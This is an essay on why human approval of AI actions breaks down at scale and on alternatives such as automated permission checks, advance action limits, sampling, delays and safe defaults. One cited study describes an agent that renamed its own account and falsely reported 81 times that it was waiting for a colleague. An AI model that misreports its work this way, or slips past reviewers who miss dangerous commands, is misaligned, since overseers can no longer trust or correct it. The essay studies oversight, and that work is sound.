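Suppose 1,000 laboratories each send one request a day, and every request could wait until the next morning. If each takes five minutes to review, a day's requests would take about 83 hours. One approver working eight hours a day could answer them all only by spending 29 seconds on each.

If the approver keeps taking five minutes per request and each laboratory stops until it gets an answer, a laboratory gets an answer every ten or eleven working days instead of every day. The approver then limits how fast all 1,000 laboratories can work, even though none of their requests are urgent.

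The load in such a case is

u = n × h / (k × T)

where n is the number of projects, h is the time needed to handle one request, k is the number of approvers and T is the working time between one project's requests. Long experiments help by making T larger. If the laboratories asked only once per thirty-day experiment, they would send about 33 requests a day, and one approver could deal with those in under three hours.

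Physical projects are also expensive, which limits n. An organisation that can pay for 1,000 laboratories can probably pay for the 11 approvers they need, plus a few more to keep the queue short. Many laboratories will already employ a scientist who could approve the work. Coding agents don't need buildings or animals, and if 1,000 of them each asked a five-minute question every ten minutes, 500 approvers would have to be on duty at all times. The objection is therefore strongest for work like coding, where results also arrive fastest.

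### Plans that take too long to judge

Five minutes may be far too short to review a single request. Suppose an AI thinks ten times as fast as a person, day and night, while a five-day experiment runs. By the end, it has done as much thinking as a person would in 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. If a reviewer then spends a 40-hour week studying its next plan, they have two minutes for each of those 1,200 hours.

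Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as when a reviewer could read the nine-line theorem statement instead of the 199-page paper. But no proof checker exists for a plan to test a drug or build a factory. The reviewer can still judge some plans without following the reasoning. If the plan is to give 40 mice a well-known compound in a secure laboratory, little can go wrong even if the AI's theory is nonsense. A plan whose steps are individually harmless but dangerous in combination is much harder to judge.

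Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined where long AI tasks go wrong by having an AI model read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original mistake typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible about two-thirds of the run's length later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it.

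One run they describe took place in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported 81 times that it was waiting for Alex's reply. A supervisor who read only those reports would have found nothing odd. The name of the person who received the message would have revealed the mistake at once, so the supervisor needed to read very little, but had to know where to look. (The study covers only failed runs, so it can't say how often long runs fail.)

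### How people approve coding agents

Coding agents provide the best data on approval because they request it so often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

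People also hand more decisions to agents as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent do everything without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them may therefore have switched from approving actions beforehand to supervising by watching and stepping in.

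A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since nearly all the requests may be harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an example from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 720 would have required a person's permission under the usual settings. An automated reviewer refused seven of them. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 720 would have worked 60 hours, or more than eight hours per refusal. Very few people can stay alert for that long when the right answer is almost always yes.

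Anthropic tested how alert people are when reviewing permission requests. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

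Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. People might do better when their own data are at risk. But the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that the number of requests was part of the problem.

### When people do try to check

People can also miss errors while working hard to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't detect. The instructions warned that those tests covered only basic functions.

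For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero, would reveal the error, while rerunning the supplied example would not.

The participants corrected the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. Most of them had made some effort:

| How far they got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
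| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error from that evidence | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

They corrected the other two in different ways. In 34 of the 43 cases where the error remained, the participant rated their confidence that the program was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation therefore can't find its weak approvals by asking approvers how sure they are.

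Beginners corrected about 17% of the errors and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Taking more time may also have helped. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 on the others, though the longer figure includes the time they spent correcting it. If careful approval takes longer in the same proportion, it nearly doubles the workload. An approver who spends 60% of their time on quick reviews would need about 112% of it for careful ones, so the queue would grow without limit.

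A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the hidden error came right after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants corrected it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they corrected it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### What organisations do

Many organisations have kept the load down by giving their agents less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the developers of 86 AI agents that were in use or on trial. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the developers who answered a question about evaluation relied on people to check the results. At one company, an agent suggests how to repair a failing computer system and an engineer carries out the repair.

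The survey also supports the slow-world argument. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and some companies let work pile up for an hour or overnight. Few of these organisations needed an immediate answer, so most could wait for a person. But the data are from 2025, and agents can now work for much longer without help. Limiting an agent to ten steps sacrifices more of its usefulness if it could have completed a thousand.

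### Twenty seconds per target

The gravest reports of hasty approval concern Israeli air strikes in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a program that rated how likely people were to belong to armed groups, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

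The same officers said the military had examined a sample of several hundred names and found that the program was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there, and checking their sex would have removed only the women among them.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described the system as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts and the military's description of its rules could both be accurate, because requiring an independent examination doesn't ensure that analysts have time for it.

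A strike on a person who is moving around may have to happen within minutes, but analysts can settle days earlier whether that person belongs to an armed group. Working ten hours a day, 100 analysts could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in 37 days. The officers said their superiors kept pressing them for more targets. If so, the checks took 20 seconds mostly because the military wanted to strike so many people and assigned so few staff to check them, and much less because events moved quickly.

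### The rubber-stamp argument

For frequent, repetitive requests, the coding data support Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that approvers will stop properly reviewing what they approve. But users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of whole plans, compared with 3% of single commands. They can hardly be approving plans by reflex, though they may often reject one because they want something different rather than because they have noticed a danger.

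The software industry also provides some evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's other worry, that less careful competitors will win. Anthropic made its automated check the default for many customers in August 2026, and OpenAI offers a similar one. Among Anthropic's business customers, users who adopted the check completed about 25% more code changes, partly, perhaps, because busier programmers were keener to adopt it. Still, a company that insisted on human approval for every command would be at roughly that disadvantage, even though human approval caught only about one dangerous command in seven.

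An international group of more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff reached a similar conclusion in the shared priorities for AI safety it drew up after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. As agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, the group wrote, it becomes impossible for people to approve each action. That is true of an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, but an agent that takes ten is no harder to supervise than before. The group recommends that people decide at set points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that agents earn more freedom by proving reliable.

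### Ways to reduce the load

The most direct remedy is to ask people about fewer and larger decisions. If a plan takes an hour to read and replaces 100 five-minute requests, it saves more than seven hours. Many programmers already work this way. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) did little monitoring while their agents worked, but they set limits before giving an instruction and worked out plans with the agent before it started. However, one mistaken approval can then cover all 100 steps. The agent may also run into something the plan doesn't cover, and then it has to ask again or act without approval.

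Reviewers can also check a random sample. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 similar actions a day, one in 100 is harmful, and a reviewer examines 50 of them. The reviewer has about a 40% chance of seeing a harmful action each day and a 92% chance over five days. If the reviewer recognises only 39% of the errors, as in the study of 36 programmers, the chance of catching one over five days falls to about 63%. Sampling works well for discovering persistent faults, but it is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm because 95% of the harmful actions go ahead unexamined.

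Reviewers can spend more of their time on the actions that matter most if requests are ranked by what is at stake. An engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four agents at once with automated approval, but goes back to checking items one by one when the work affects other teams. Ranking can also shorten the wait for urgent requests. If two of the 11 requests an hour in the earlier example go to the front of the queue, their average wait falls from 60 minutes to about 10, while the average for the other nine rises to 71.

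However, somebody or something has to do the ranking, and a dangerous action ranked low may never reach a person. In two of the companies that Pan and colleagues studied, an AI model scores its confidence in each result. Experts review the doubtful results and a random sample of the rest, in case the model is wrongly confident. The quality of the ranking considerably affects how much people have to review. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. At five minutes per review, that difference adds eight hours of work over 1,000 tasks.

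When one approver is nearly overwhelmed, hiring a second can cut the wait by much more than half. With 11 requests an hour and two people sharing a single queue, the average time to an answer falls from 60 minutes to about six. But this adds a second salary, and each approver now has nothing to approve more than half the time. Good approvers may also be scarce, especially if the plans require rare expertise. When many people share the work, each sees only a fraction of the requests. Fifty approvers who each pass one harmless order for chemicals may not notice that the fifty orders together make something dangerous.

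AI can help with the reading by summarising a plan, pointing out its riskiest steps or filtering requests before a person sees them. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and did equally well in long and short sessions. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't keep people safe, but points out that the check still let 11% through.

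A person reviewing those remaining commands would have added little. The check missed 116 of the 1,053, and the testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%, compared with the 13.6% they caught overall. The commands the check missed were therefore also harder for people to recognise. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

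AI help is less reliable with long plans than with single commands. In one test that Wang and colleagues describe, the best of six leading models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of the runs it examined. A supervisor who relies on such a model's summary saves hours of reading, but can't tell which mistakes it omits without going back to the plan.

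## What can people approve when an action cannot wait?

If an action can't wait for a person's answer, people can still decide beforehand what the machine may do by itself, how fast events may move, and what happens if no answer comes in time. Suppose an intruder needs 27 seconds to get from one computer to the next, and the company's security staff need ten minutes to approve a response. The company can authorise its software to disconnect an infected computer without asking. It can slow the intruder down, for instance by limiting how many customer records anyone may copy in an hour. Or it can block every unfamiliar connection until someone checks it.

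If people authorise the action in advance, the approval time H drops out of the condition A + H + X ≤ N + W. Slowing events lengthens the action window W. With a default, the condition is still unmet, but people lose less when the answer comes late.

### Setting limits in advance

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) proposes a detailed form of advance authorisation for AI systems that write, defend and test software. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", which defines the actions the machine may take at its own speed and the bounds on each. The organisation must be able to reverse any of these actions within a time it can tolerate. People check a sample of them afterwards and can stop the machine at any moment. All other actions wait in a queue for approval, and if one of them cannot wait, the machine may not take it at all. The organisation accepts missing some chances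 to act, because otherwise any emergency would widen the machine's powers.

| Action | What Ghanem would allow |
|---|---|
| Block a suspicious source for a limited time | The machine acts alone |
| Disconnect a working server | The machine acts alone if the organisation has tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person approves |
| Install a repair that the machine wrote | The machine acts alone if fixed tests check the repair and software can undo it automatically; otherwise a person approves |
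| Attack a live system to test its defences | A person approves each target |
| Change the limits themselves | A person always decides |

Ghanem expects that, when there are many actions, checking a sample of them within well-chosen limits will catch more errors than approving every one, but reports no experiment to test this hypothesis. The paper covers only software, and Ghanem notes that people often cannot reverse what a machine does in the physical world.

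Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, give a formal definition. Their "delegation envelope" D contains every action a that passes four tests:

D = {a : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

The symbol ∧ means "and". The action must fit what the person asked for (σ), be based on evidence the organisation accepts (ε), follow a permitted method (π) and be within the machine's authority (ι). For example, a travel agent program might hold a new flight without asking for approval, provided the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It would have to use the current travel policy and recent fares, and it could not buy the ticket.

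A machine can seldom be certain that an action passes all four tests. A second version of the definition sets a minimum probability that the action passes them all, and this minimum is higher for more severe actions.

### Isolate the computer, keep the data

One of Armesto and Kolb's examples is a security program that may isolate a computer from the network but may not delete its data. They leave the thresholds to each organisation, but comparing costs is a simple way to set one. If p is the probability that the computer is infected, acting is worthwhile when

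p > loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right)

Suppose that isolating a healthy laptop costs £200 in lost work, and isolating an infected one prevents £20,000 of damage. The program should then isolate any laptop with more than about a 1% chance of infection. Once a laptop is off the network, wiping it immediately instead of waiting for a person might save another £500 if it is infected, but might destroy work worth £100,000 if it is healthy. The program should therefore wipe a laptop without waiting only if the chance of infection is above about 99.5%.

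Wiping the laptop can also wait. If the program notices the intruder after 10 seconds, decides in 2 and disconnects the laptop in 3, it finishes 12 seconds before the intruder would have reached the next computer. The disconnection can be reversed, and it gives staff the rest of the day to decide whether to approve wiping the laptop, which can't be undone.

The weakness is the low threshold, because 99 out of 100 laptops with a 1% chance of infection are healthy. An attacker who knows the threshold could fake suspicious behaviour on every laptop and cause the defending program to shut the business down, even though each isolation would be within the limits. Armesto and Kolb point out that permitted steps can add up to something the organisation forbids, as when the same employee drafts a payment and then approves it. The limits therefore have to cover sequences of actions too. For example,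 the company might let the program isolate up to 20 laptops an hour and require approval for any more.

### Cases the limits did not foresee

A program that had to stop and ask after isolating 20 computers in an hour would have been nearly useless at the shipping company Maersk in June 2017, when destructive software called NotPetya spread through its network. Staff needed more than two hours to disconnect the whole network, and Maersk later had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers.

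Whoever sets the limits has to guess which emergencies will happen. The designers of Spain's emergency system planned for too little generation, but the blackout came from too much voltage. The machines did what people had authorised, in a situation those people had not foreseen. In such a case, a list of permitted actions can leave the machine with no useful action to take, whereas a list of forbidden actions can let it do harm that nobody thought to forbid. The first failure is usually easier to repair, which is a reason to prefer short lists of permitted actions, except where failing to act is itself the disaster.

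Vague wording also makes it unclear which actions a person has approved. Armesto and Kolb suggest rewording the limits without changing their meaning, then counting how many actions change status. If the two versions together allow 1,000 actions, but 50 of those are allowed by only one version, the envelope is 95% stable, and the approver can't know which of the 50 they have agreed to.

Some organisations will use a second AI to check that the first stays within its limits. Ghanem warns that two models with similar training may overlook the same faults, and proposes comparing the checker's miss rate on the first AI's faults with its miss rate on faults from other sources. If the checker misses 30% of the first AI's faults but 10% of the others, the ratio is 3, and the check is much weaker than it appears. Ghanem would repeat the measurement whenever anyone updates either model.

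Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people should give a machine more authority only where there is evidence that it detects its failures and recovers from them safely. They add that a takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control. At Knight Capital, staff could have disconnected the trading system at any time, but they did not know soon enough that they should.

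### Permissions that expire

An authorisation that was sensible when given may become dangerous days or even seconds later. One reason to suspend it is a recent mistake by the AI. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's past errors helped to predict its next ones in both datasets they tested. One contained 52 errors in 78 recorded coding sessions, and the other 270 failures among 9,017 decisions in a benchmark. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their labels for the coding errors are provisional.

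They model the error rate as a baseline plus an extra amount after each error, which fades with time. Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, and each error adds three an hour to that rate, with the added amount halving every ten minutes. The rate is four an hour right after an error, 2.5 after ten minutes and about 1.4 after half an hour. An organisation could therefore require case-by-case approval for half an hour after each error and then restore the agent's freedom, but this works only if somebody notices the error.

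Evidence also gets old. In the coastal defence simulation, a confirmed threat stayed valid for ten seconds after the last sighting. Monzon Baeza (2026), in *Decision Age*, works out how old the evidence typically is when a system requires several sensors to agree. If n sensors each report once every P seconds, at unrelated moments, and a report takes d seconds to arrive, the average age of the evidence for a decision that needs k of them is

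d + P × k / (n + 1)

With six sensors that each report every ten seconds and a one-second delay, the newest report is 2.4 seconds old on average, and the system can use it if one sensor's report is enough. If all six must agree, the system has to rely on the oldest report, which is 9.6 seconds old on average.

Monzon Baeza simulated a port with six sensors, including a radar, cameras and a drone. A boat at 30 knots covers 100 metres in about 6.5 seconds, so evidence older than that counted as too old to act on. The evidence was never too old when four sensors had to agree, but it was too old in 14% of decisions with five sensors and 62% with six. A faster AI would not help, because the delay comes mainly from waiting for the sensors.

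Requiring sensors to agree still reduces false alarms. If each sensor independently raises a false alarm one time in ten, at least five of the six will do so about once in 18,000 times, and all six once in a million. Requiring all six to agree instead of five therefore cuts false alarms by a factor of 55, but it leaves the system with stale evidence most of the time.

Monzon Baeza suggests, as a direction for later work, that an authorisation to use force could lapse when the evidence for it passes an age set by policymakers. But if the boat is hostile, the lapse would stop the defence just when its sensors are working poorly.

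### Slowing the world down

Stock exchanges have the best-known rules for slowing events. In the United States, all share trading stops when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below the previous day's close:

| Fall in the index | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | A 15-minute halt, unless it is 3:25 pm or later |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

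The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread. Single shares have their own limits, which replaced the rule of June 2010. The price of most large companies' shares may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. For most other shares the limit is 10%, and it is wider for very low-priced shares and for many shares near the end of the day. If trading stays at the limit for 15 seconds, it pauses for five minutes. The five-second pause in the flash crash mainly helped other programs, but during the 15-minute pause under the 7% rule, a manager can read a report and decide whether to keep selling.

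A halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt, because traders hurry to sell before it begins. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a closure after 7%. On 7 January the market reached both limits after about 15 minutes of actual trading. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed slowing trade all the time. They had found that gaps between the price of an S&P 500 contract in Chicago and a matching fund in New York typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, although the profit from each gap had hardly changed. Under their proposal, an exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then execute all the matching ones at a single price. With a tenth-of-a-second interval, a firm that is 5 millionths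 of a second faster than its rivals would benefit from its speed only if news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second, which would happen with one piece of news in 20,000.

These frequent batch auctions would end most of the race for speed, but a tenth of a second is too short for a person to approve a trade. Auctions ten minutes apart would give people time, but would leave everyone else with prices up to ten minutes old.

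Reactor designers can give operators days before they must act. The AP1000 can go 72 hours without them because a tank above the reactor holds about 2,900 tonnes of water. Gravity pulls the water down over the steel shell around the reactor, and the water carries heat away as it evaporates. Heating and evaporating a tonne of water takes about 2.6 billion joules, so the tank can remove about 29 megawatts for three days, or 0.8% of the reactor's heat output at full power. That is enough because the heat the fuel still produces after shutdown falls below that level within the first day.

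China's HTR-PM plant needs even less help. In 2023 engineers cut off the cooling to each of its two reactors in turn, and both cooled down without any emergency system. This was possible because each cubic metre of core produces only about 3 megawatts of heat, compared with about 100 in a common pressurised-water reactor. Such a low power density makes the reactor heat up slowly, but it also means the reactor has to be very large for the little electricity it generates.

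Such systems can fail too. One reactor at Fukushima in Japan had a cooling system that could run for hours without pumps. When the tsunami of March 2011 cut the power to its controls, the system signalled its valves to close, a response its designers had intended for when a pipe broke. For hours, many of the people responsible for the reactor believed the system was still cooling it.

Since October 2025, the main retail banks in Singapore have held or rejected online transfers that would take more than half the money out of a large account within a day. This gives the customer 24 hours to notice a theft. The delay also affects legitimate transfers, so someone buying a house must plan around it.

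### Who can impose a delay

An exchange can halt trading because all its trades pass through its computers, and a regulator can halt all exchanges at once. A bank controls its own accounts, and an engineer controls the size of a water tank. Each can slow events even if the person who wants to hurry doesn't agree.

A delay stops working if the people it slows can go elsewhere. The American exchange IEX delays every order by 350 millionths of a second to protect slower traders, but most trading takes place on other exchanges. Taiwan's stock exchange traded in batches for years, then switched to continuous trading in March 2020, as most large exchanges had done long before. A thief who cannot empty a bank account in Singapore can look for victims who keep their savings in cryptocurrency, where no bank can hold the transfer. In war, a defender cannot slow the attacker's missile.

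A delay can also hold up the people it is meant to help. In September 2021 a faulty update to Compound, a lending service that runs on a blockchain, began giving away tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Compound's rules required about a week of voting and waiting before any change took effect, with no exception for repairs, so the developers found the fault at once but could not fix it right away. Organisations that slow dangerous actions should therefore let someone stop those actions quickly.

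### Choosing a safe default

When people can't foresee the action or slow events, they can choose what the machine does while it waits for them. It can stop, stay in its current state, or act and then reverse the action if nobody confirms it.

Network engineers use reversal when they change a router's settings remotely, because a mistake might cut off their own connection and leave them unable to correct it. On Juniper routers, an engineer can apply a change provisionally, and the router restores the old settings after ten minutes unless the engineer confirms the new ones. The engineer therefore approves the change after it has taken effect. Reversal would not work for a message to customers, because it can't be undone once they have read it.

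Many trains brake automatically if the driver stops responding. Stopping is usually a safe default because waiting does little harm beyond making the passengers late, however long the investigation takes. But on 6 November 1972, a fire broke out on a train in Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. The crew stopped the train, as the rules required for any fire, and 30 people died, most of them from the smoke. Japan's railways later changed the rule so that a burning train would keep going until it was out of the tunnel.

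A default that suits one situation can do harm in a similar one if the machine confuses the two. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over to get out of traffic, which is usually safe, but it dragged her about 6 metres.

An aircraft in flight has no default action that stays safe for long. It can't stop, and it can circle only until it runs out of fuel. Giving control back to a person may also be dangerous. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off. Holding the usual angle and engine power would have kept the plane flying, but the surprised pilots put it into a steep climb. Although the sensors recovered within about a minute, the plane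 lost lift and fell into the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

Engineers can still find default actions for particular moments of a flight. Many American F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over if the plane is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. It rolls the plane upright, pulls it into a climb, and then returns control to the pilot. It has saved several pilots who had fainted or become disoriented.

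When a crew sees what may be an incoming missile, both firing and waiting can kill people. Suppose a missile that gets through would kill 20 people, and a friendly jet that resembles it carries two. To minimise expected deaths, the crew should fire whenever the chance of a missile exceeds 2 in 22, or 9%. Commanders may reject a rule under which most of what they shoot down could be their own jets. But a rule to hold fire until the crew is sure also leads to some deaths. People can choose in advance which mistake they would rather risk, and they can improve the identification signals so that the crew faces the choice less often.

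### Acting on a prediction of approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an AI that predicts a person's answer instead of waiting for it. The AI estimates how highly the person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano developed the idea mainly as an alternative to giving an AI a goal of its own, but it could also make approval faster. If the prediction takes a hundredth of a second, the approval time H is almost zero.

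*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* says that an approval-directed AI would not lie to its supervisors, because they would not want it to, but that the idea is much harder than it sounds. Such an AI also has an advantage over real approval under time pressure, because it predicts what the person would conclude after long thought, and an intelligence officer with 20 seconds per target has no time for that.

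The person has to rate actions carefully. Christiano imagines an AI that must decide whether to drive over a bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing. If the person rates the best action 1 and all others 0, the AI drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. If the person instead rates a short detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.999, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so the AI takes the detour.

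The prediction may be wrong, and a high accuracy rate can hide this. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve more than nine in ten of its requests, so a program that always predicted "yes" would be more than 90% accurate and would never stop a dangerous command. A useful program has to predict the rare refusals well, and it has few examples of them to learn from.

Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating makes prediction errors worse, because it favors actions the AI has overestimated. If the person would rate 1,000 possible actions equally, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring action will typically look about 0.32 better than it is.

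Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a more serious objection, which Christiano summarises in a comment on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics. An AI that learns to predict a person's approval may settle on a general rule, for instance that the person approves of whatever maximises some quantity. The rule could fit every past answer and still lead the AI to do something terrible in a new situation, perhaps even kill the users. The person would refuse if asked, but the AI relies on its prediction instead of asking.

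People can reduce the risk by answering a random sample of requests afterwards and comparing their answers with the AI's predictions of them. They can also have the AI ask whenever it is unsure and there is time, and let it act on predictions only within limits they have approved. The predictions then only help the AI choose among actions people have already permitted.

### What European law requires

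The European Union's AI Act does not generally require case-by-case approval. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps to select job applicants, decide on loans or manage the safety of electricity supplies. The developer must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

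- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article comes closest to case-by-case approval in its rule on systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider the check disproportionate.

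Authorising actions in advance seems compatible with the Act's other requirements, provided people can step in. When a decision takes a hundredth of a second, people can exercise the right to override it "in any particular situation" only by reversing it afterwards or by not using the system for such decisions. The stop button depends on there being a safe state to stop in, and an aircraft in flight may not have one. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover missiles.

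None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It left the wording of Article 14 unchanged. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. One reason for the postponement was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers are meant to follow. They had published one of these standards by October 2026.

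### Does approving limits count as human approval?

When an action cannot wait, people can approve limits on it in advance. One view is that this counts as human approval and may be the better kind, because people who set limits can take weeks, consult experts and run tests, while someone who answers a request may have seconds. Limits also reduce the number of requests people must answer, which leaves more time for those that remain. Ghanem argues that people need not approve individual actions as long as somebody decides what the system is for, answers for the results and can stop it. The American policy on autonomous weapons likewise calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force without requiring a person to approve each shot.

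The other answer is that nobody has approved the action that takes place. The person who set the limits did not know which laptop, aircraft or city it would affect, and might have refused if asked. Afterwards they can say they never chose it, and the machine cannot be held responsible. Armesto and Kolb concede that an authorised action may still be wrong, since the policy behind it may be harmful.

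Surgeons and patients have long had this problem, because a patient under anaesthetic can't approve anything. Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear, but once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that instead. In 1905 Minnesota's supreme court held that the operation was unlawful, even if skilfully done, because she had not consented to it and her life was not in danger. Her agreement counted as approval for the right ear, although she could not have confirmed it once she was unconscious. A form letting the surgeon do whatever he thought best might have covered the left ear too, but by signing it she would have been approving his judgement rather than a particular operation.
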